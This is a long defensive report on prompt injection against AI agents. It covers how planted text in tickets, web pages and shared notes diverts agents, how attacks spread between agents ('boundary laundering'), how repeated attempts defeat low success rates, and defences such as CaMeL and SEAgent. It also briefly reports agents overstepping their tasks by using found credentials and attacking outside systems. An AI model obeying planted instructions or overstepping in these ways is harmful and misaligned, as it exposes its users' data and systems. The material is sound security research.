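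Irregular built the company for the experiment, including the weaknesses the agents found, and some of its instructions pressed the agents to get round obstacles. The results therefore show that agents can behave this way on ordinary tasks, but not how often they do so in real offices. The agents' instructions and surrounding software seem to matter a great deal. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model in the same hacking test attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers use for coding.

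At the invented company, the engineering agent might find the cloud credential while investigating a fault and use it to restart a server, trying to fix the problem. The fix, as with an attack, is to remove the credential from the host.

### Starting as the worker

An assumed-breach test of this route gives the tester the ability to run code as the worker in a copy of the system. The tester then lists every identity they can obtain.

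He begins with *I*₀, the set of identities whose credentials the worker holds or can request. Let *G*(*I*) be the identities that someone with all the credentials in a set *I* can obtain. He then repeats

*I*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ ∪ *G*(*I*ₙ)

until a round adds nothing new. He has to consider the credentials together, because some systems require two. At Hugging Face, neither the repository key nor the VPN key was enough to download the code. A signing key adds every identity whose tokens it can sign.

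Attackers don't always start with code execution, so he should also work out the first set for weaker flaws. The HDF5 flaw only let the agents read files, and the flaw in Microsoft's video product only let an attacker send requests.

| Where the worker's credentials come from | Flaw that reads files | Flaw that sends requests | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Yes, if the worker can read its own process files | No | Yes |
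| Token and key files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Metadata service | No | Sometimes; many require a special header that the attacker may be unable to add | Yes, unless a network rule blocks it |
| Secrets stored in the cluster | Only those attached to the worker as files | Rarely | Only if one of the worker's identities may read them |

For each identity, the tester records what it can read and change, when its credentials expire, and whether they work from a machine outside the company. Permission settings usually show what the identity can read and change. To check whether credentials work from outside, the tester tries to enrol an outside machine in the company's network with a decoy VPN key. If the network accepts the machine, he tries the same key again, because a single-use key would have limited the agents to far fewer than 181 nodes.

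He also records which requests the system refused and which identity made each one. A refused request may still succeed under another identity on the list that has the permission, as the agents found with Hugging Face's secrets.

If the application serves several customers, the tester has the worker process a file from one test customer. The tester then uses each identity in turn to look for another test customer's marker record in storage, caches, image registries and the worker's leftover temporary files. The tester also changes a test image in a shared registry to see whether one customer could replace an image that another customer runs.

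At the invented company, he starts on the engineering agent's host. The cloud credential is in *I*₀, and its permissions determine what the next round adds. He should then delete the credential from the host and run the list again, because the metadata service may supply another with the same permissions.

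## How often a foothold becomes a wider compromise

Published success rates for attacks on AI agents range from zero to more than 90%. This is partly because studies test different models and attacks, and partly because researchers count different things as success.

Suppose a stranger files tickets at the invented company. He wants the support agent to leave an instruction in the shared notes, so that the engineering agent will run his code. In some attempts, the support agent starts to follow the ticket but then goes back to answering it normally. In others, it writes the instruction in the notes, which is all the ticket asked for, and the engineering agent ignores it. In a few, the engineering agent runs the code, and the stranger can use the host. A tester could report three rates for the same batch of tickets:

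- The diversion rate is the share of attempts in which the model starts to follow the planted text.
- The completion rate is the share in which the agent does what the text asked.
- The onward-access rate is the share in which the attacker gains access beyond the first component.

Papers use "attack success rate" for more than one measure, and even completion of an attack can be judged strictly or loosely. *AgentDojo*, a widely used set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, uses a strict check: an agent that sends money to the wrong account has not completed the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compares this with a relaxed check that requires only a call to the tool the attacker named.

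### Agents that start an attack but don't finish it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an attacker could divert a web agent from its task and how often the agent then completed the attacker's goal. The researchers ran their own copies of GitLab, a code-hosting site, and a Reddit-style forum, both taken from an existing benchmark for web agents. The attacker could only do what an ordinary user can, such as open an issue or write a post. The researchers paired each of 21 attacker goals with two harmless user tasks and two ways of planting the attacker's text, which gave 84 tests.

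A program checked the website's final state to determine whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. GPT-4o judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the text had diverted it. The table converts the paper's headline percentages into counts. All these agents had a defence, either a warning in the system prompt or training to rank instructions by source.

| Model | Diverted, of 84 | Completed the attacker's goal, of 84 |
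|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 3 |
| o1 | 72 | 14 |

The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that the agent's first action served the attacker in nearly half of the cases they examined. Afterwards it sometimes returned to the user's task, and it often got confused and clicked on something irrelevant. They call this "security through incompetence".

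The attack that diverts an agent most often doesn't always do the most harm. When the researchers hid the instruction in a link's address, they diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81% of tests but never got it to complete the attacker's goal. When they used plain text, they diverted it in only 26% of tests, but the agent completed the goal in 7%. The agent worked from screenshots, which may not have shown the whole address.

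*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same tests and counts every diversion of the agent as a successful attack, even if the attack is never completed. That makes sense for testing a defence, because an attack can't be completed unless the agent is diverted. But reading those figures as completion rates would greatly overestimate the damage.

The *WASP* completion rate doesn't measure onward access either. The paper labels seven of its 21 attacker goals as "gaining access", such as making the attacker an owner of the user's project. Others, such as getting an insulting comment posted, give the attacker no new access.

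### From a web page to the user's computer

An agent that controls a whole computer can do more damage than one confined to a browser. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether text on a web page could get such agents to harm the machine they were running on. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with help from a forum, with 24 attacker goals. Varying the wording of the user's request and of the attack produced 864 test cases.

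In the main tests, the researchers placed each agent directly at the page with the planted text, because some agents couldn't find the page by themselves. They ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92% of cases and completed it in 66%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64% of cases and completed it in 43%.

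OpenAI's Operator agent did much better, attempting 14% of the attacks and completing 8%, but much of its protection came from asking the user for approval. When the researchers approved every request, the rates rose to 48% and 31%.

The gap between attempted and completed attacks was widest for theft, which required the agent to find a file on the computer and send it out through a website. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted theft in 88% of cases, but no agent completed one there or on the file-sharing site. On the chat site, where sending something takes fewer steps, GPT-4o completed 30%. Theft was the closest of these attacks to escalation, because it crosses from the web page to the computer and back, and it was also the hardest for these agents to finish.

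### Whether more capable models finish more attacks

If agents fail to complete attacks mainly because they are incompetent, more capable models should complete more of them. The fairest comparison in *WASP* is between GPT-4o-mini and o1, which ran in the same software and had the same kind of training to rank instructions. GPT-4o-mini was diverted in 54% of tests and completed no attacks, while o1, the more capable model, was diverted in 86% and completed 17%.

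Liao and colleagues later tested newer Claude models on 50 cases, this time making the agents find the planted text themselves. They inspected each result by hand.

| Model | Didn't reach the text or finish the attack | Ignored or detected the text | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 3 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 9 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 38 of 46 |
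| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Claude Opus 4.5 almost never failed by accident, and its completion rate rose to 83%. Opus 4.6 never failed by accident, but in half the cases it recognised the attack and carried on with the user's task. Greater capability removed the protection that came from mistakes, but by Opus 4.6, detecting attacks provided about as much protection as mistakes had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

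The 50 cases had worked best in the main tests, so 83% is not an average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed all 50 when the researchers placed it at the planted text, compared with 43% of the full set.

Later results also suggest that resistance depends more on training than on capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the model's family and training method predicted them better than its general ability did. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

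*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in a browser. The researchers wrote those attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers, because most of the original optimised texts are unpublished. They warn that a 0% success rate for their versions does not imply 0% for the originals.

A more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, while better training makes it start fewer, so the two can push the completion rate in opposite directions. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer set of 40 long tasks, should help separate these effects because researchers can use it to measure how success changes with the number of steps over which a planted instruction must persist.

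### Tailored attacks and repeated attempts

A low attack success rate may mean only that the testers used old attacks. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an evaluation of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model released in October 2024. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks and trying them on others. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked without changes in the banking, travel and chat environments.

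CAISI then looked separately at five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57% but varied widely between goals. Downloading and running a malicious program was one of the most successful and also one of the most serious, because the attacker can use that program to attack the rest of the system. A company that sees only the average can't tell whether the attacks that succeed are the serious ones.

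When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. An attacker who can send another email or file another ticket for free can do the same. If each attempt had the same chance *p* and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.57 and *n* = 25, this is almost exactly 100%. The measured figure was lower because the goals weren't equally easy. For instance, an average of 80% could come from four goals that the attacker always reaches eventually and one that the attacker never reaches, no matter how many attempts they make.

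The model is long out of date, so the percentages are history. The effect of repetition still appears in tests of newer models.

### Rates in recent system cards

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes prompt injection results for several attempt counts in its system cards, which describe each model and the tests Anthropic ran before release. The first row below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the second from VentureBeat. For the newest models, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the rates after 15 attempts, and TechFeed gives the rates after one. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

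| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

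The two Gray Swan tests use different attacks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the older test because the attacks in it had almost stopped working on Anthropic's models. The last two rows can be compared with each other but not with the first.

How often an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the graphical interface with safeguards on, the attacker succeeded against it within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

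The same model can also look safe or highly vulnerable depending on how successful attacks are counted. Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. That figure is the share of individual attacks that worked, whereas the 63% in the table is the share of cases in which at least one of 100 attempts worked.

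Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety that improved most. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic ran that test on its own software, and the scenarios weren't a random sample of real situations. Even if they had been, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The 2.0% rate in the broader Gray Swan test also suggests that the problem has become much smaller but isn't solved.

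*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for another company's model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Without added defences, one of 43 attacks succeeded. Because there were so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 0.1% to 12%.

The companies' injection figures can't be used to rank them because each company reports different results. According to a VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026, Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent use and for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI published a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google published none. All the rates in this section are for attacks on single agents, so they don't measure how often an attacker gets from one agent to the next component.

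### The little evidence on onward access

Few studies measure how often an attack spreads past the first component. The closest are Triedman and colleagues' tests of multi-agent systems. After one agent read a planted file, another often ran the attacker's program, but all the models tested date from 2024.

*MUZZLE*, published in 2026, describes an automated system that searches for attacks on web agents. The system found 44 distinct attacks that worked from start to finish, three of which crossed from one application to another. These figures don't measure how often real attacks spread between applications, because the system searched for distinct attacks and didn't sample real attackers' attempts.

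*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) follows attacks on security-testing agents stage by stage. The attacker first sets up a decoy system. The agent downloads a program from it and runs it, which gives the attacker control of the isolated machine where the agent works. The attacker then tries to reach the computer of the person who started the agent. The paper notes that this won't always succeed and lists separate goals for attackers who stop earlier. A test that reported only full compromises would miss attacks that achieved only these earlier goals.

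### Counting the stages of published attacks

Brodt and colleagues counted how many of their seven attack stages were included in each of 36 known attacks from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, their introduction gives at least 15, and their table contains 22. Fifteen of those 22 are from 2025 and 2026, so the introduction seems to have left out the seven from 2024.

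| Year | Attacks | Average stages | Four or more stages | Includes lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.8 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 | 17 | 3.9 | 13 | 7 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 3.8 | 22 | 11 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that the number of stages per attack has risen steadily. But most of the increase in the average came between 2023 and 2024, and their sample has only three attacks from 2023. The average has barely changed since 2024.

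The number of stages is also a poor measure of how far an attacker got. Nearly every attack has at least three, because the researchers count getting text into the model, overcoming its restrictions and achieving the goal as separate stages. The fourth is often persistence, which they count even when the planted text was only in a stored email. EchoLeak therefore has four stages, although it involved one assistant and no lateral movement. An attack that ran malware through the coding agent Devin has only three, although the attacker gained control of a machine.

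Other researchers might count the same attacks differently. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers can skip or combine stages and that the boundaries between them aren't always sharp. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the stages as an optional way to describe an attack, in which one part of a planted text may serve several stages.

Even a perfect count of the 36 cases couldn't show how often a foothold leads to a wider compromise, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed. These are prominent cases, and people rarely publish an attack that failed at the second step. In the public competition, about 97% of attempts failed, but nobody could have worked that out if the organisers had published only the 8,648 successful attacks. Most of the 36 are also demonstrations by researchers, who may add a further stage to make the result more interesting, while a thief would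 stop once he had the data.

The list still shows that the risk is more than theoretical, because in 11 cases someone got planted text or its effects past the first agent, application or user.

### The chance of getting through the invented company

A company can estimate the risk for its own system by measuring how often each step of an attack works when all the earlier steps have worked, then multiplying those rates. The rates below are invented.

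| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The support agent follows the instruction in the ticket | 0.1 |
| The instruction reaches the shared notes intact | 0.6 |
| The engineering agent follows it | 0.3 |
| The attacker's code runs on the host | 0.5 |
| The code finds a cloud credential that works | 0.4 |

The chance that one ticket leads to the cloud account is

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0036.

For the support agent, the diversion rate is 10% and the completion rate is 6%, but only 0.36% of tickets give the attacker the credential. That looks reassuring until he files more tickets. Over 500 independent attempts, his chance of at least one success is

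1 − (1 − 0.0036)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84.

Suppose the company improves the support agent so that it follows half as many planted instructions. The chance that it follows the instructions in a given ticket falls to 0.05, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds falls to 0.0018 per ticket. An attacker who files 500 tickets still has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and can get back to 84% by filing about twice as many. To bring the chance over 500 tickets down to 5%, the company would have to reduce the rate at which the agent follows planted instructions to about 0.003, or one ticket in 350.

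If the company removes one arrow, for example by deleting the credential from the host, one of the factors becomes zero, and so does the product, however many tickets the attacker files. This holds only for that path, because any other route to the cloud account has its own probabilities.

### Why attempts are not independent

The 84% assumes that every ticket starts from the beginning and that one failure says nothing about the next attempt. Neither is quite true.

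Persistence helps the attacker. A planted note stays in the file after the ticket is closed, so the later steps get further chances without a new ticket. The first two steps put an instruction in the notes 6% of the time, and the last three then succeed 6% of the time in each session. If the engineering agent reads the note in 20 sessions before anyone removes it, the chance that at least one leads to the credential is

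1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 0.71.

Each ticket now has a 0.06 × 0.71 ≈ 0.043 chance of success, about 12 times as high as before. With 50 tickets, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, higher than his earlier chance with 500.

Shared weaknesses can help or hurt an attacker. Suppose one support agent in ten follows every planted instruction and the others follow none. For a company that doesn't know which kind it has, the chance of a successful attack on each ticket is still 0.0036. But the chance of at least one success over 500 tickets is about 10%, because nine agents in ten never follow a planted instruction. The system-card results show a milder version of this pattern. After 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, no attack had succeeded in about 37% of cases. That figure would have been below 1% if every attempt in every case had had the same independent chance of success.

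An attack that works on one company's agent may also work on other companies' agents, whether they use the same model or a different one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes "universal" attacks that worked on several models, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model he has access to and use it against a company whose system he has never tested.

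The steps within one path can depend on each other too. If both of the invented company's agents run on the same model, wording that gets past the first is more likely to work on the second. Suppose this raises the third chance from 0.3 to 0.9. The chance of success for one ticket then triples to 0.0108, and the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds rises above 99%. A tester who measures the engineering agent separately should therefore include the wordings that worked on the support agent. If he uses only new wordings, he may measure 0.3 when the chance for an attacker who reuses successful wording is 0.9.

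### Reporting that no path turned up

A red team that fails to reach the cloud credential has to explain why, because several different results look like a failed attack.

| What the team saw | What its report can claim |
|---|---|
| The code or a permission blocked the action | The tested identity could not take this action by this route, with the current configuration |
| The model declined every time | No success in a stated number of attempts, with these wordings and this version of the model |
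| The agent couldn't do the task even when an authorised employee asked | Resistance could not be measured |
| The team didn't try the arrow | Untested |

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* accounts for the third case by reporting one model's security as unmeasurable because the model was too weak to use the tools properly. A low attack success rate for such a model does not measure its defences, and the company may replace it with a better one.

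An agent can also look secure because it delays acting. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default system prompt, but the agent often put off payments when it lacked details. To test its resistance properly, the researchers had to add a prompt telling it to act without asking questions. A report should therefore include the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed during the test.

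When a model declines every time, the report should give an upper limit as well as the zero. For *n* independent attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If the support agent ignores all 60 test tickets, the team can say only that the true chance of it obeying one is probably below 5%. With the other four figures unchanged, a 5% chance per ticket gives an attacker with 500 tickets a 59% chance of succeeding, as worked out above. To claim that this attacker's overall chance is below 5%, the team would need about 1,050 test tickets without a success. Even then, the limit covers only attacks like the ones the team tried.

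Testing the whole path at once gives even weaker evidence. If each ticket has a 0.0036 chance of success, a team that files 60 tickets will see no success about 80% of the time. The report should give a separate figure for each step, including steps tested from a foothold the owner granted, so the owner can see whether the path failed at one point or several.

The team should also keep the planted texts, the system prompts and the exact version of each model, so that someone can repeat the test. Repeating it isn't always possible. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* doesn't check the earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had retired the model before the paper was ready.

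## Limiting what a compromised part can reach

After a test, a company can use injection filters to make an arrow in its access graph less reliable for an attacker, or it can remove the arrow by taking away a permission or credential. Removing the arrow works against every attacker, whatever text they write. An attacker moving from the public form to the cloud account first meets the defences that act on text.

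### Filtering the text that enters a model

An injection filter checks text before the model receives it and removes or rejects anything that looks like an instruction. It checks the text that passes from the ticket to the support agent and from the notes to the engineering agent. A company can add a filter without changing the rest of the application.

*INFUSE* tested two general-purpose safety classifiers as filters, on tasks chosen because attacks on them usually worked. The attack success rate fell from 58.2% to about 44%. Telling the agent to follow only its original instruction, and repeating this after every command, cut the rate to 14.3%. The defences weren't all tested on exactly the same cases, so the comparison is rough.

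Filters can also interfere with ordinary work. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two filters each cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%. The agent still completed 90% of its tasks with one of them, PromptArmor, but only 40% with the other, which used the DeBERTa model.

Attackers can also adapt to filters. In *PISmith* (2026), an attack method trained to beat such defences succeeded within ten attempts in 63% to 96% of cases against three filters protecting one small model.

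A filter makes the first step less likely to succeed but doesn't affect the later ones. An attacker can compensate by filing more tickets, and once one gets through, he can reach the same database, notes and host as before. Retesting requires attacks tailored to the filter, and the result is valid only until the company changes the filter or the model.

### At most two of three abilities

Willison's three conditions for data theft suggest a stricter approach, which is to keep any one agent from meeting all of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

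- **A:** processing untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** changing state or communicating externally

The last of the three is broader than Willison's condition, so the rule also covers attacks that delete or alter records. An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The connection the company cuts depends on which ability it gives up. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant can visit any website, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A coding agent can change production systems, so the company filters what it reads by author. Meta accepts that some useful agents don't fit the rule well, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.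 It also warns that users may confirm a request without reading it.

Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, and tells companies to map their whole workflow, including every data source, agent and tool. The invented company's engineering agent, for example, has abilities B and C, and it also has A because strangers' text ends up in the shared notes. A reviewer who thinks of the notes as internal would miss this and approve the agent. Filtering notes by author wouldn't help if the filter accepted every note because the support agent had written it.

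Memory causes a similar problem because the rule applies to one session. An agent can save a stranger's text in one session and load it in another that seems to have no untrusted input.

A tester can check a design that relies on the rule by putting marker strings in every public input, then searching the input logs of each agent that has both B and C over several sessions. If a marker appears in an agent's logs, that agent has all three abilities.

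### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent process text from strangers without letting that text determine the agent's tool calls. It divides the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

1. **Plan.** A planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, summarises it and saves the summary.
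2. **Run.** An interpreter runs the program and stores the ticket's text in a variable. The planning model never receives the text.
3. **Process.** The program sends the ticket to a second model, which has no tools, and gets a summary back.
4. **Track.** The interpreter records which sources each value came from.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the arguments and their sources with the developer's policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

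If the ticket asks for another customer's record, the second model may write a misleading summary. But it can't query the database, and the program contains no step that queries it.

The text can still affect the arguments of a planned call, which is how the guest got access to the front door. A policy could catch this, but only if the developer anticipates the problem and writes one. If the program has branches, the text can also determine which branch runs.

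*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two weaknesses that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's software. The interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though it depends on untrusted data, particularly when the dependence comes from a branch the program didn't take. And when CaMeL retries a failed program, the failures can leak information.

The main drawback is that the agent has to plan first, so it can't add a tool if it turns out to need one halfway through. Planning first suits a support agent with routine tickets better than an engineering agent, which has to choose each check based on the last result.

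### Tests of CaMeL by other researchers

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, tested it on teams of agents built on five models. Each agent had its own CaMeL, without extra policies. *The Devil is in the Context* used newly generated attacks. *INFUSE* tested a much simpler version, a gate that checks an agent's shell commands against a policy derived from the user's request.

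| Test | Attack success without the defence | With it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer, on a separate set of tasks |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL, compared with 90% with PromptArmor |
| *INFUSE*, simplified gate on GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 31.5%, compared with 54.0% without it |

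The gate in *INFUSE* made no measurable difference to attack success on any of the five models. This is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because the model in that test still read the untrusted text and could change its plan. The scoring may also have hidden some of the gate's benefit. A judging model counted an agent as compromised if it followed planted text even partly, so an agent could be counted even if the gate had blocked its harmful command.

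The rates in *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests they come from only about 40 cases. A real drop in completed tasks still seems likely, since Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a drop with every model.

CaMeL is worth using for routine tasks in which a wrong tool call would do serious harm, because it keeps planted text out of the planning model however well the attacker words it. On GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 13.4 percentage points. That loss looks large given that attacks succeeded only 0% and 1.5% of the time without CaMeL. But those attacks came from an existing benchmark, and CAISI's experience with tailored attacks shows that such figures can greatly understate the risk.

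### When one protected agent instructs another

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, nine of the 4,745 attacks got past agents that were each protected by CaMeL, all of them when one agent gave work to another.

Researchers demonstrated the problem with a team of three agents. The first queried a database of job applicants, the second sent messages, and an orchestrator gave them both instructions. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included a summary of the data in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that sent the email.

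The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes to the next agent. They prove that some request can cause it in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can use results in later requests.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one field for the instruction and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded against it, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

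Multi-CaMeL covers agents that call each other directly and leaves shared stores, such as the invented company's notes, to future work. If the company's software starts the engineering agent with a note as its task, the planning model receives whatever the stranger got into that note. If the agent treats notes purely as data, they can only affect which of the steps already in its plan it takes. That is safer, but awkward for an agent that needs the notes to find out what has gone wrong.

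A retest should therefore send a planted request through both agents, because testing each one separately could miss the failure.

### Blocking forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, lets agents plan as they go and checks each tool call against the route that information has taken so far.

First, someone labels the parts of the application. A tool's labels cover whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether the output is trustworthy; and whether the output is personal. Agents and retrieval stores are labeled for trustworthiness, and stores are also labeled for privacy.

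While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of what passes between them. Before allowing a tool call, it checks the graph for a path that matches one of its policies. One policy denies the call if an untrusted outside source comes earlier on the path, however many agents are in between, and the tool can make a moderately or highly sensitive change. This is how SEAgent stopped the attempt to use a text message to get Slack uninstalled through two agents.

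No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Without SEAgent, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. For attacks that pass from one agent to another, the evidence is a case study.

The 0% is less surprising given that the policies forbid whole classes of path, including the ones these attacks use, and that the researchers labelled the benchmarks' tools themselves, with help from a language model. It matters more how much legitimate work the policies block, which Ji and colleagues measured on another benchmark, API-Bank. They found no false alarms in tasks that needed one or two tools, and a rate of 5.1% in tasks that needed more. There were two false alarms, both because Wikipedia was labelled untrusted. The researchers switched off the policies when they tested performance with teams of agents.

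A support agent would probably do worse, because nearly all its work starts with text from outside. The policy above would stop it from changing a customer's address even when the customer had asked for the change. The company could have SEAgent send the call to an employee for approval instead of denying it, but then the protection depends on employees reading the requests.

SEAgent also allows any call that matches no policy, so a missing label can leave a path open without warning. A tester should try one forbidden path for each policy, plus one through an unlabelled tool. The checks follow fixed rules, so the tester can send the tool calls directly and needs to try each only once.

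Ji and colleagues make two assumptions that exclude many of the cases described earlier. They assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes the copied Postmark tool, poisoned tool descriptions and the malicious LiteLLM package. SEAgent checks the calls to a tool but can't check what the tool's own code does. They also assume that agents overstep only when outside text prompts them to, but OpenClaw and some agents in Irregular's simulated office overstepped without it. SEAgent's checks wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion either, because the intruders ran code and used stolen credentials directly, so Hugging Face had no tool calls from its own agents to check.

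### Permissions for one task and one customer

Permissions limit the damage even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. They restrict an agent's access to data and services, such as the support agent's access to the customer database.

The first decision is whose permissions the agent should use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take. Using the permissions of the person who starts the agent can be a mistake, as when ServiceNow's agents handled a low-privilege user's ticket with an administrator's permissions. A support agent is safer with the permissions of the customer who wrote the ticket.

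At the invented company, a small service outside the support agent could issue a database token for each ticket. The token would open only the record of the customer who logged in to write the ticket, and would expire when the agent closed the ticket. The service has to be separate because an attacker who took over the agent's code could otherwise issue a token for any customer's record.

Suppose the company has 100,000 customers and receives 200 tickets a day, and an attacker controls the support agent for five days. He can read all 100,000 records if the agent has access to the whole table, but at most 1,000 if it gets a token for each ticket that covers only that customer's record. Using these tokens makes the agent somewhat less convenient, because it can't look anything up for a visitor who hasn't logged in, and an employee has to deal with tickets that concern two customers.

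| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights for one customer | Reading or changing anyone else's record | Some tickets need an employee | With one test customer's token, request the other's marker record |
| Short-lived tokens | Use of a stolen token after it expires | A long job may fail halfway | Copy a token, wait until it expires and try it |
| Narrow tokens | Use of the token for other data or actions | Someone has to define each task's needs | Try the token on every service that might accept it |
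| A separate identity for each agent | One stolen key opening several agents' services | More keys to issue and track | Revoke one agent's key and check that only that agent stops |

Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who is still inside the system, because he can request a new one whenever the old one expires. They would have helped in the Cline case, where the stolen token never expired.

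### Agents that nobody uses

An enabled agent keeps its arrows in the graph even if nobody has run it for months. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks for a 2026 report. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in the past 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in the past 180. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a request to a web address that didn't check who had sent it. Of all the agents, 19% used keys that never expired.

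The sample comes from one vendor, whose customers may not be typical. The 44% is a better estimate than the 76% of how many agents are abandoned, because an agent that runs once a quarter can go 60 days without running. Removing unused agents is still one of the easiest defences, since hardly anyone depends on them. An agent that seems unused may run once a year, so the company can revoke its credentials first and delete it later if nobody complains. To retest, the tester sends a request to each old address and tries each old key.

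### Containing code on the host

When an agent's job is to run code, the company should assume that some of the code will be hostile. The company can limit what that code reaches from the machine.

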